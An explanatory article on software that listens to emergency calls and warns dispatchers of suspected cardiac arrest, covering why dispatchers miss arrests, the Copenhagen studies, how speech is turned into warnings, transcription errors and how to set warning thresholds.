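# AI that listens to emergency and clinical conversations and warns staff: design, oversight and evidence

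## Emergency calls and the conditions that are missed

Some emergency dispatch centres run software that listens to live calls and puts a warning on the dispatcher's screen when the conversation resembles a particular emergency. The dispatcher answers the call, judges its urgency, sends help and instructs the caller (some services split these jobs), and decides how to respond to the warning. Clinics have begun to use related software during consultations. Researchers have studied such warnings most closely for cardiac arrest, especially in Copenhagen, with software from the Danish company Corti. Seattle now runs Corti's software on all its medical 911 calls.

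### One call from start to finish

Emergency calls in Denmark go to 1-1-2, where a general call centre answers and passes medical problems on to a medical dispatch centre. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) analysed some of the recordings from Copenhagen's dispatch centre, which then served 1.7 million people and took about 110,000 emergency calls a year. The dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics with extra training. They open with "How can I help you?", find out whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and consult a national index that recommends a response for each complaint and degree of urgency. The responses range from an ambulance without lights and siren to an ambulance plus a mobile critical care unit with a physician on board.

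Other services work from a script. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) describes the one used in Western Australia, the Medical Priority Dispatch System. Call-takers there need no clinical qualification. They first ask for the address and phone number, then whether the patient is awake and breathing. In *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) timed 200 recorded calls in Scotland, which was using the same system. Getting the location and contact details took a median of 36 seconds.

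If the answers point to cardiac arrest, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and talks the caller through chest compressions, which is known as dispatcher-assisted CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation). In the Scottish calls, all of which the dispatcher had recognised as cardiac arrests, a median of 151 seconds passed between the caller confirming that the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally and the first compression. Some of that time was spent getting the patient flat on the floor. This step took a median of 136 seconds when callers worried that the patient was too heavy, compared with 33 seconds for other callers, and the longest attempt lasted more than 11 minutes.

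### Why minutes matter

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping, and the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally. News headlines often confuse this with a heart attack, which is a blockage in the blood supply to part of the heart. Few people survive an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) cites survival to hospital discharge of 11.7 per cent in Europe and 4.5 per cent in Asia. Farquharson and colleagues quote estimates that the chance of survival falls by 10 per cent for every minute without CPR, and that CPR from a bystander raises survival up to fourfold.

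Until the ambulance arrives, the treatment is whatever the dispatcher can get the caller to do. Compressions do little harm to someone whose heart is beating compared with the good they do in a real arrest, so European guidelines tell rescuers to assume an arrest in any unresponsive person whose breathing is absent or abnormal.

### How often dispatchers miss an arrest, and why

Dispatchers are usually said to miss about one in four out-of-hospital cardiac arrests. That figure goes back to *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017), a review of 16 observational studies with 6,955 patients, in which dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9 per cent of arrests. The rates ranged from 14.1 to 96.9 per cent, and differences in skill are unlikely to explain all of that range. Some researchers counted an arrest as recognised if the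 dispatch code said so, others relied on the words in the recording, and one group counted the sending of two ambulances. Several excluded calls in which the caller was not with the patient, which are among the hardest. The lowest rate came from an Italian service where dispatchers had no decision tool. A later review, *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024), put recognition at 79 per cent, with a range of 46 to 98. A quarter is therefore a reasonable middle value for missed arrests but a poor benchmark for any one centre, which would have to measure its own rate.

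The most frequently reported obstacle is the patient's breathing. In 30 to 60 per cent of arrests the patient goes on gasping, snoring or drawing weak breaths after the heart has stopped, which doctors call agonal breathing. Callers mistake it for real breathing and answer "yes" when the dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing. Perera and colleagues sorted what callers said about breathing into 23 categories, using 375 calls that Western Australian call-takers had coded as arrests. In 32 of those calls the caller said at some point that the patient was breathing, but 22 of the 32 patients were in arrest. The share of patients in arrest must be far lower among all calls where the caller says "yes", because the call-takers already suspected an arrest in all 375. Ambulance call-handlers interviewed for *All sorts of colours of emotions* (2025) described hearing the gasps in the background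 while the caller insisted that all was well. One of them said that new staff are easily persuaded. On a bad line, people also confuse "breathing" with "bleeding".

The cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss seem to include a disproportionate share of patients whom CPR could have saved. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that dispatchers are less likely to recognise an arrest when the patient has agonal breathing or the caller describes a seizure, yet these patients are more likely to survive. When the caller says that the patient is dead, dispatchers are more likely to recognise the arrest, but the patient is less likely to survive. A recognition rate counts all arrests equally, so it does not reflect these differences in survival.

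Cardiac arrest is also harder to recognise when the caller is not with the patient. Alfsen and colleagues listened to 21 Copenhagen calls from December 2012, 13 with a missed arrest and 8 with a recognised one. When dispatchers learned that the caller was not at the scene, they dropped the cardiac arrest questions and sent a response based on the description alone. One man, calling from another part of the country, relayed what his mother had told him about her collapsed husband, and the dispatcher sent a basic ambulance. But the caller was right beside the patient in 9 of the 13 calls with a missed arrest, so distance can explain only some of the failures.

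A caller's distress can make a condition harder or easier to recognise. When asked about the colour of his face, the spouse of a 94-year-old man said there was no time and hung up, and an ambulance went out without lights and siren. Dispatchers who stop to calm a caller lose time and sometimes lose track of the conversation. Yet Kirby and colleagues cite a Taiwanese study in which recognition was highest with the most hysterical callers, and a French one in which a calm caller gave false reassurance. Tone of voice is therefore an ambiguous clue for people, and presumably for software too.

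Callers with medical training pose a different problem, because the call can become a chat between colleagues instead of a series of questions. In one Copenhagen call, a nursing home staff member described a 98-year-old resident as "fairly unconscious" and breathing now and then. The dispatcher agreed that the breathing was slower, said that this settled it, and hung up. It is unclear how common this is. Kirby and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 328 calls as evidence that dispatchers recognise fewer cardiac arrests when a health professional calls, but Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite the same study as showing no difference.

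Recognition also comes later when a caller offers a diagnosis ("he's had a stroke") and the dispatcher pursues it before asking about consciousness and breathing. Some dispatchers never ask about breathing. The evidence that strict use of the protocol helps is mixed. In one Danish service, recognition rose from 82 to 93 per cent after staff had trained to use the protocol on every call, but a Finnish study found no better recognition in the calls where dispatchers had kept to it.

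When a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest, the patient may still get a fast ambulance. In 5 of the 13 missed calls in Copenhagen, dispatchers could tell that something was badly wrong and sent the strongest response, including a physician. But they did not give CPR instructions. A warning would have to prompt them to do so while the caller is still on the line.

### What a support layer may do

Software that gives such a warning is a support layer, which means it only adds information or warnings to a professional's work. It may turn speech into text, display a suspicion of cardiac arrest, or suggest that the dispatcher ask about breathing again. It cannot treat patients, refuse care, send or hold back an ambulance, or lower the urgency of a call. If it crashes, the dispatcher carries on with the call.

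Software that sends or refuses help by itself is a different kind of system from software that advises a dispatcher, even if both use the same model, because no one checks its errors before they affect the patient. A false alarm takes a crew away from someone else, and a missed cardiac arrest leads to a refusal of help. When the software only advises, the dispatcher can ignore a false alarm and may well catch an arrest that the model missed. This protection lasts only as long as dispatchers keep making their own judgments. A dispatcher who starts to treat the absence of an alert as "no arrest" has handed part of the decision to the software, even though its permissions haven't changed.

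According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* (2018), Corti's co-founder, Andreas Cleve Lohmann, called its software "a human augmentation tool, not a human replacement tool", but conceded that full automation could make sense in large cities with no emergency call handling.

### Three measures of accuracy

Anyone who compares software with dispatchers needs three numbers, and advertisements tend to supply one. Take 10,000 invented calls, 100 of them cardiac arrests:

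| | Arrest | No arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,700 | 9,720 |
| All calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system or person recognises, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of calls without the condition that the system leaves unflagged, here 9,700 of 9,900, or 98 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 80 of 280, or 29 per cent.

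In this example, the system handles 98 per cent of ordinary calls correctly, yet seven in ten of its warnings are false. Ordinary calls outnumber cardiac arrests by 99 to 1, so even a 2 per cent error rate produces more false warnings than correct ones. If arrests were ten times as common, about four in five warnings would be correct. The example's arrest rate is close to the real rate in Copenhagen in 2014, when 918 of 108,607 emergency calls (0.8 per cent) were for cardiac arrests.

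Accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is close to useless here because a system that never gave a warning would score 99 per cent, higher than the 97.8 per cent for the system in the table.

Sensitivity is also easy to raise by accepting more false alarms, so a claim about it means little without the number of false alarms. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a theoretical comparison in which asking only about consciousness, instead of the usual two questions, raised the share of arrests found from 90 to 100 per cent but tripled the number of patients not in arrest who would get an arrest response.

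### Copenhagen's recordings and the claims of 2018

Speech software entered emergency dispatch through Copenhagen's archive of recorded calls. The city's emergency service had tracked what happened to the patients and had already measured how often its dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, so a company could both train a model there and compare it with people. Corti did both, using more than 150,000 recorded calls. Freddy Lippert, who headed the service and had co-written the Copenhagen study of missed calls, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the first results looked too good to be true. He asked for a second run on new calls, and the model did well again. In April 2018 Corti and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), a non-governmental organisation, announced pilots in other countries. HTN's *AI platform pattern with European Emergency Number Association* reported that, on calls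 from 2014, the software had a sensitivity of 93.1 per cent against 72.9 for dispatchers, a specificity of 98 per cent, and a time to recognition of 48 seconds against 79.

Other figures circulated at the same time. The Next Web's *Europe launches a heart attack-detecting AI for emergency calls* (2018) gave 95.3 per cent for the software and 73.9 for dispatchers. The dispatchers' figure matches the median in Viereck's international review. This may be coincidence, or somebody may have compared the software's result on Danish calls with dispatchers' results from a dozen countries. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Medical Services*, the European Union's summary of a grant of about €1.4 million to Corti, repeats 73.9 and 95 but puts the time saved at almost three minutes, compared with 31 seconds in the April announcement. EENA wrote of "up to 95% accuracy", apparently meaning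 sensitivity.

The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported early objections that the full study was unpublished, the number of false positives was unknown and the software could not explain its decisions. It also asked who would be liable for an error. The April figures allow a rough estimate of the false positives. A specificity of 98 per cent over 158,330 calls without an arrest means about 3,200 false warnings. With about 2,000 true warnings, the positive predictive value is around 39 per cent.

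Closer study found smaller gains. In the peer-reviewed Copenhagen paper of 2019, the software recognised 84.1 per cent of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 72.5 per cent. In the French and Italian pilots, its recognition rate was 5.5 and 3.9 percentage points higher than call-takers', according to EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, which staff of EENA and Corti wrote together. They attributed the modest results partly to training data, which included 81 hours of French calls and 95 of Italian, compared with 7,211 of Danish. The Italian model also raised false alarms on 3.49 per cent of calls without an arrest, compared with 0.53 per cent for call-takers.

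Nearly all of these numbers come from comparing software with dispatchers on recorded calls, so they do not measure whether a warning changes what a dispatcher does. The software and the dispatchers detect many of the same cases. In a Swedish study, the model alone caught 6 per cent of arrests and dispatchers alone caught 4 per cent. A warning can improve recognition only in the first group, and only if the dispatcher believes it over a caller who says that the patient is breathing. A randomised trial that began in Copenhagen in spring 2018 tested warnings on live calls and found that they did not significantly increase recognition.

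Bloomberg Businessweek cited Danish findings that 30-day survival triples when the dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest, but that compares different patients and does not measure the effect of adding a warning. Even if software saves 31 seconds in recognising the arrest, the caller still has to get the patient onto the floor and begin compressions, which took another two and a half minutes in Scotland.

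## How a live conversation becomes a warning

In the Copenhagen trial, the warning on the dispatcher's screen read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. To produce the warning, the software copies the sound of the call, cuts it into short pieces, turns the speech into text, and calculates a score from the text. If the score passes a preset limit, called the warning threshold, the software shows the warning. It repeats these steps for as long as the caller and dispatcher talk.

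### From the telephone line to text

Telephone audio makes speech harder for a computer to recognise. Copenhagen's emergency service stores its calls at 8,000 samples per second (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023, *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*). A recording at that rate holds no frequencies above 4,000 hertz, so it loses much of the difference between an "s" and an "f".

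Both voices may also share one audio track, as in the English-language emergency calls that *MultiQT* (Havtorn, Latko and colleagues, 2020) used to describe how Corti processes live speech. Software can try to separate the speakers, but this adds its own errors. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), recordings with more word errors tended to have more speaker errors too (a correlation of 0.43). During long stretches of overlapping speech, the alignment tool gave every word the same timestamp. A system that only checks which words were said doesn't need to separate the speakers.

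Corti's software takes in sound one second at a time. For every hundredth of a second, it calculates 40 numbers describing how much energy the surrounding 20 milliseconds hold at different pitches. These numbers go into the speech recogniser, the model that turns audio into text. Fifty times a second, the English version gives a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, an apostrophe, a space and a "blank" that stands for no new letter. The Danish version does the same with the Danish alphabet. A decoder then picks the likeliest symbol at each moment, merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that "bb-l-uu-e" becomes "blue". This procedure can produce strings of letters that aren't real words.

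Accounts of the Copenhagen recogniser differ slightly. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, calls it a convolutional deep neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along the sound. Wenstrup and colleagues, who reused the recogniser from the cardiac arrest project, describe convolutional layers followed by layers that carry information along the recording in both directions. It was trained on 3,811 randomly chosen 1-1-2 calls, 173 hours in all, transcribed by hand. Because the two-way layers draw on later sound, they suit finished recordings better than live calls, so the version that ran during calls may have been different.

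### From text to score

The text then goes to a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that the call concerns a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested the software on recordings in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*. It gave a yes-or-no result at the end of each call, which they named as a limitation for live use. For the live trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) had the model recalculate the probability every second from everything said so far, so a warning could appear as soon as the probability passed the threshold.

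Neither paper says what kind of classifier this was. The closest published model is the stroke model of Wenstrup and colleagues, who say the service now uses the arrest model daily in a similar setup. Their classifier turns the transcript into a "bag of words", a long list that records which words, word sequences and word fragments have occurred but mostly ignores their order. Five small neural networks each convert the list into a score between 0 and 1. Each network has its own threshold, so the researchers shift its scores to put that threshold at 0.5 before averaging all five.

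Researchers deleted one word at a time from the transcripts and recalculated the stroke score to see which words affected it most. "Blood clot", "double vision" and "suddenly" raised the score, while "tetanus" and "pregnant" lowered it. "Ambulance" had the most influence. Call-takers on this helpline seldom send one, so the word probably shows that the call-taker has already recognised an emergency. A model that relies on the call-taker's conclusion can look accurate on recordings but be of little help during a call.

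The arrest software may have the same weakness. In the 2019 study, it flagged 655 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers had recognised, but fewer than half of the 253 they had missed. By the end of a recognised call, the transcript may well contain the dispatcher's CPR instructions. Copying the dispatcher can't fully explain the gap, however, because in calls where both recognised the arrest, the software flagged it an average of 26 seconds before the dispatcher or caller first mentioned an arrest or CPR. Some calls are also harder for both dispatchers and software.

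Scoring every second gives the software many chances to be wrong. The arrest calls in the trial lasted almost seven minutes on average, which is about 400 scores per call, and one high score is enough for a warning. This seems to have done little harm in Copenhagen, where specificity was 97.4 per cent on live calls and 97.3 per cent on recordings.

### An invented call

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed in the kitchen, and the service has set its threshold at 0.70. The words and scores below are made up, but IAED Journal's *Better Run at Longer Life* lists blue lips and gasping among the clues for such software. The score changes every second, but the table shows only some seconds. The text runs both voices together, as a single audio track would.

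| Second | Text added since the previous row | Score | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | what is the address | 0.01 | No warning |
| 19 | fourteen mill lane please hurry | 0.02 | No warning |
| 27 | my husband hes on the kitchen floor | 0.10 | No warning |
| 34 | is he awake no he wont wake up | 0.37 | No warning |
| 41 | is he breathing yes yes hes breathing | 0.24 | No warning |
| 49 | hes sort of snowing | 0.25 | No warning |
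| 58 | his lips are blue | 0.61 | No warning |
| 64 | hes stopped no there he gas | 0.66 | No warning |
| 65 | ps again | 0.78 | Suspect cardiac arrest |

At second 41 the caller's "yes" lowers the score, much as it might reassure a dispatcher. Eight seconds later she says "snoring", a sign of agonal breathing, but the recogniser outputs "snowing" and the score hardly moves. If it had recognised the word correctly, the mention of blue lips might have taken the score past the threshold at second 58, seven seconds earlier than it did. At second 64 the word "gasps" is split between two pieces of audio, so the score rises only when the rest of the word arrives.

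The dispatcher heard "snoring" and may have suspected a cardiac arrest well before the warning at second 65, in which case the warning changes nothing. But if the dispatcher had accepted the answer "yes, he's breathing", the warning is a chance to ask again.

### Models that work on the sound itself

A recogniser that outputs only letters discards all other sounds, including gasps, so the classifier receives information about agonal breathing only if someone on the line describes it. A model that processes the audio directly could in principle detect the gasps themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* mentions smart speakers and audio surveillance as possible ways to detect arrests, but detection is easier with a microphone in a quiet bedroom than through a frightened caller's phone. Direct audio classification can work well when the sounds are short and known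 in advance. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) reports 98.54 per cent accuracy in sorting Korean recordings into "save me", "help me" and everything else.

Havtorn and colleagues used real emergency calls to test what sound adds to a speech recogniser's transcript. Their model tracks whether the call-taker has asked about the address, the problem, and the patient's age, breathing and consciousness. A support layer would need this information to suggest a missing question. Annotators marked the start and end of every question in 525 calls, which took about half an hour per call. The researchers then trained one version of the model on sound, one on the transcript and one on both. They compared the versions by F1 score, which combines the share of questions found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect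 score is 100.

| | Sound only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker's questions | 70.3 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Mentions of symptoms | 53.3 | 75.1 | 76.9 |

Adding sound to text raised scores by about two points in each task. For symptoms, a keyword search of the text scored 73.7, nearly as high as the neural networks. That comparison slightly favors text over sound, because the researchers had made the symptom labels by searching human transcripts for keywords.

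Sound helped more as the transcript got worse, which is when a dispatch centre would need it most. But a model doesn't automatically use sound when the text fails. When the researchers scrambled the text, the ordinary combined model found no questions at all. It reached an F1 score of 68.6 only after they had scrambled the text at random during training, which forced it to learn from sound as well.

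The model was worst at detecting questions about breathing, which matter most for cardiac arrest and were the rarest of the five types. It missed about 40 per cent of the time spent on them, and about 40 per cent of what it labelled as a breathing question was something else. A reminder to ask about breathing would therefore often appear when the dispatcher had just asked.

### Why the two-step design persists

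The recogniser has to be trained on calls that someone has typed out word for word, while the classifier needs only a record of how each call turned out, which a patient registry can supply for hundreds of thousands of calls. A service can also reuse the recogniser for another condition, as Wenstrup and colleagues did for stroke. On 344,030 helpline calls from 2021, their model found 63.0 per cent of strokes, compared with 52.7 per cent for call-takers, and a larger share of its alarms were correct (24.9 per cent compared with 17.1). This comparison also used recordings. People can also read the transcript afterwards to see why a warning appeared.

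None of the more elaborate classifiers the researchers tried, including a Danish language model already trained on large amounts of text, did significantly better than the five small networks. The researchers suspect there were too few strokes to learn from. A Swedish cardiac arrest system has the same two-step structure, with one neural network for recognition and another for classification. Its developers had 3,944 cardiac arrest calls to work with, according to ILCOR (2024), the international committee that reviews the evidence on resuscitation.

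### Large language models

A large language model could assess the whole transcript as it grows. It might handle a statement like "he was breathing, but now he isn't" better than a bag-of-words model, and it could produce a one-sentence explanation with each warning. A service could try one without collecting thousands of labelled calls.

Few published studies have tested large language models in this role on live calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies from January 2021 to August 2026 and found two that relied mainly on a large language model. In one, GPT-4o mini chose the most urgent of four ambulance requests and agreed with paramedics 76.5 per cent of the time. In the other, language models played both the dispatcher and the caller in simulated calls. The review excluded conference papers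 and preprints, where such work tends to appear first, so it may have missed others. Lee and colleagues list invented output, slow responses and privacy among the concerns. A warning threshold is also harder to set for a language model. A small classifier produces a number each second that a service can compare with a limit, but a language model's stated probability may mean little until someone has checked it against real outcomes.

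### Delay, and where the software runs

The computing takes very little time. On a single graphics card, Havtorn and colleagues' question-tracking model took 6.2 milliseconds to process each second of sound, so one card could in theory follow 161 calls at once. That time apparently excludes the speech recogniser, which has to run first. The software must also wait for each second of sound to finish before processing it. Processing sound from many calls together almost doubles the number of calls per card but adds about half a second of delay.

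Most of the delay before a warning comes from the conversation. In the Copenhagen trial, the model's alerts came on average 80 to 83 seconds into the call. Calls there begin with a handover from the police, which takes about 15 seconds, followed by the address and the first questions, which also take time. Even a faster computer can't give a warning before someone has said something that points to a cardiac arrest.

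A centre can run the software on its own machines or send the audio to a provider's data centre. Copenhagen's trial used a server inside the dispatch centre's network, which could send alerts straight to the dispatcher's screen. Helse Bergen, a Norwegian health trust, planned to transcribe stroke calls with Microsoft software on local machines. A local system keeps sensitive recordings in the building and still works when the internet connection fails. A provider can rent the centre extra capacity for busy hours and handle the maintenance.

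Cloud speech recognisers are not clearly more accurate than those that run locally. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 recognisers on 480 recordings meant to reflect conversations between bystanders and ambulance staff. Two modestly sized versions of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, made fewer errors than three Google Cloud services. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (2024) recommends a tuned copy of the smallest version of Whisper for small local devices. That copy made about 15 errors per 100 words.

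### When the system fails during a call

Copenhagen's server was too small, and the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls the centre received during the trial, or 74.7 per cent. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime affected arrest calls and other calls equally, and they extended the trial to make up for it. Downtime in everyday service can't be made up this way. The model recognised 85.0 per cent of arrests in the calls it processed, but if it is down for a quarter of calls, it can warn of only about 64 per cent of all arrests, fewer than the 77.5 per cent that dispatchers recognised. Buyers should therefore ask for the share of calls processed as well as the sensitivity.

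Dispatchers in the trial could not tell whether the model was running unless a warning appeared. That was good trial design, but it would be dangerous in daily use, because an empty screen could mean either a low score or a failed server. A small on-screen indicator could show whether the model is running. Lee and colleagues call for predefined fallback procedures for interruptions, incomplete audio and low-confidence predictions.

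The processing chain can also break without a crash. Blomberg and colleagues had to exclude calls that came through the out-of-hours service, because forwarding interrupted the chain of alerts. If the software restarts mid-call, it loses the opening minute, when callers usually explain what has happened, but it could recover that minute if the telephone system has kept the audio. The question-tracking model processed a finished 166-second call in 11 milliseconds, so the time needed to catch up would depend mostly on the recogniser's speed.

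### How recognition errors reach the warning

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Even ordinary conversation is difficult to transcribe. *CASPER* (2025), which presents a collection of spontaneous speech, tested a large version of Whisper on about two hours of the recordings and found an error rate of 31 per cent. The table compares this with results from emergency work.

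| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous conversation | Whisper, large | 31% | *CASPER* |
| English emergency calls | Corti's own, after 600 hours of such calls | 31% | Havtorn and colleagues |
| Simulated French dispatch calls | Whisper | 35.8% | Lee and colleagues |
| Simulated French dispatch calls | wav2vec, after tuning on such calls | 16.1% | Lee and colleagues |
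| Brazilian emergency calls | Wav2Vec 2.0, the best of three | 42.1% | Lee and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the recognisers because the languages and recordings differ. The French results do show how much it helps to tune a recogniser on the right kind of speech, although actors in a simulation probably speak more clearly than people in a real emergency. Work in Copenhagen also suggests that tuning helps. When Wenstrup and colleagues replaced the recogniser from the arrest project with Whisper, stroke detection became slightly worse, which they attributed to telephone noise and medical vocabulary.

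A recogniser can get a third of the words wrong and still leave enough for a useful warning, because callers repeat themselves and an arrest usually produces several clues. The Brazilian project sorted calls into four types of complaint with an F1 score of 0.745, even though its recogniser got about 42 per cent of words wrong. The warning also depends on which words are lost. Wenstrup and colleagues contrast a recogniser that drops every "uh" and writes "clot" for "clots" with one that fails only on "haemorrhage" and "thrombolysis". The first has the worse error rate but would be far better at finding strokes. Filler words do affect error rates, but recognising more of them would do little for a cardiac arrest warning. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* describes a method that raised the share of common fillers recognised from 7 to 63 per cent. The comparison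 of 12 recognisers also found that the error rate over a whole conversation did not always match the error rate on the symptoms.

A dispatch centre should therefore compare speech recognisers by the warnings they lead to. Wenstrup and colleagues did this, partly because data protection rules kept them from transcribing helpline calls to measure word errors. Some mistakes would remain even with a perfect transcript. When Havtorn and colleagues reviewed 21 calls, over half of the wrong labels they examined came from a telltale word in an unrelated sentence or from a question the caller asked someone in the background.

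### Dialect, accent and language

Errors probably fall more heavily on some callers than on others, but the emergency-call studies provide little evidence of how much. Hildt notes that the Danish system had difficulty with dialects and accents and with callers who did not speak Danish. Wenstrup and colleagues had no data on callers' accent, dialect, language or ethnicity. They cite earlier call-centre research in which speech recognisers made more errors with non-native speakers, and they expect their system to do the same. Lee and colleagues found that studies in this field often do not report who the callers were and which languages they spoke.

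Some indirect evidence comes from live use. A 2023 analysis of the Copenhagen system's mistakes, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that missed cardiac arrests often involved a language barrier, a misleading description of symptoms or a report of normal breathing. A language barrier can cause several problems. The recogniser may fail on the accent, the caller may not know the word for gasping, or the dispatcher may not get an answer to the question about breathing. Better speech recognition would help only with the first of these.

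Age and sex are easier to study because registries record them. The stroke model detected 66.3 per cent of strokes in people aged 65 and over, compared with 54.1 per cent in younger adults. Sensitivity was almost the same for men and women (63.7 and 62.3 per cent), but 28.1 per cent of alarms were correct for men, compared with 21.9 per cent for women. Strokes were rarer in calls about women (0.18 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for men), which by itself lowers the share of correct alarms. These differences are therefore not clear evidence about speech recognition. The recorded age and sex are also those of the patient, who may not be the person speaking.

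Systems are harder to train for languages in which few emergency calls are made. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol for the Welsh ambulance service, lists American English, Australian English, Danish and Swedish as the languages on which Corti had trained its system, with British English in testing. Wales would also need a system trained on Welsh, but few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there is little training data. Machine translation is one possible solution. *The Feasibility of Using Machine Learning to Classify Calls* used it on South African emergency-call transcripts in English, Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho and reported high accuracy. But the final test had only 20 cases, and people had transcribed the calls beforehand. In a live system, translation errors would add to speech-recognition errors.

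### Invented text

Some recognisers also output words that nobody said, and the risk depends on their design. Copenhagen's recogniser ties each letter to a moment of sound and uses the blank symbol for silence, so its errors tend to look like misspellings. Whisper, like a language model, bases its text partly on the words it has already output, and can turn noise or silence into a fluent sentence. In a clinic, that sentence may end up in the patient's notes.

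Emergency calls have long stretches without clear speech, for instance when the caller puts the phone down to move the patient. If the recogniser filled such a gap with "he's not breathing", the phrase would stay in the accumulated transcript and could raise every later score. An invented "he's fine now" could keep the score below the threshold while the patient is in arrest. The word error rate does not reveal this danger, because an invented word counts the same as a stray "uh". A centre considering this type of recogniser can test for invented words by running it on the silent and noisy parts of the centre's own recordings and counting the words it produces.

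## Setting the point at which the system warns

A dispatch centre that buys such software has to choose its warning threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more cardiac arrests, and sooner, but gives more false warnings. How low to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how rare the condition is.

### Why most warnings are false

In the 2019 Copenhagen study, Blomberg and colleagues ran the model on 108,607 recorded calls, 918 of them cardiac arrests. The table adds counts to the percentages they published. The numbers of false warnings are rounded figures calculated from the positive predictive values.

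| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 772 | 665 |
| Arrests missed | 146 | 253 |
| False warnings (for dispatchers, false suspicions) | 2,920 | 1,350 |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 104,770 | 106,340 |
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

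With 117 ordinary calls for every arrest, the model's error rate of 2.7 per cent on ordinary calls produced almost four false warnings for each true one. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of all calls that are cardiac arrests, is 0.85 per cent here. The system warns correctly on 84.1 per cent of those calls, so correct warnings make up 0.841 × 0.0085, or 0.0071, of all calls. It warns falsely on 2.7 per cent of the remaining calls, so false warnings make up 0.027 × 0.9915, or 0.0268. Together, warnings make up 0.0339 of all calls, and about 21 per cent of them (0.0071 ÷ 0.0339) are correct.

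Before any warning, the odds that a call involves an arrest are 1 to 117. A warning multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (the share of calls without an arrest that get a warning), which is 84.1 ÷ 2.7, or about 31. The odds are then about 1 to 4, so the patient is probably not in arrest, even though the warning is strong evidence. For half of the warnings to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.7 per cent.

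A positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, applies only to the mix of calls it was measured on. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 2,980 calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. The model combines the transcript with the patient's hospital records and prescriptions, and 54.1 per cent of its stroke predictions were correct. But the researchers had collected extra stroke calls, so strokes made up 23 per cent of the set. The centre takes about 56,000 calls a year and was the first to assess roughly 415 stroke patients in each year studied, so the real share is nearer 0.7 per cent. At that prevalence, with the measured sensitivity of 80.6 per cent and specificity of 79.6 per cent, only about 3 per cent of warnings would be correct, and the centre would get about 11,000 false warnings a year.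 The researchers caution that their 54.1 per cent figure is probably too high. They left the threshold at 0.5 and plan to tune it later.

The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024) describes a system that listens for agonal breathing in bedrooms and wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of sound segments. Each segment lasted about 2.5 seconds, so the system made 515 false detections in 164 hours, or about 25 in an eight-hour night. A buyer of software that rescores a call every second should ask for the false-positive rate per call.

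### Warnings per shift

Suppose that a dispatcher takes 40 emergency calls in a shift, that arrests are spread evenly over shifts, and that the model makes the same errors as it did on the 2014 recordings. The dispatcher would then see:

| | How often | In 200 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| False warning | about once a shift | 215 |
| True warning | once in 3 or 4 shifts | 57 |
| True warning of an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed | once in 23 shifts | 9 |

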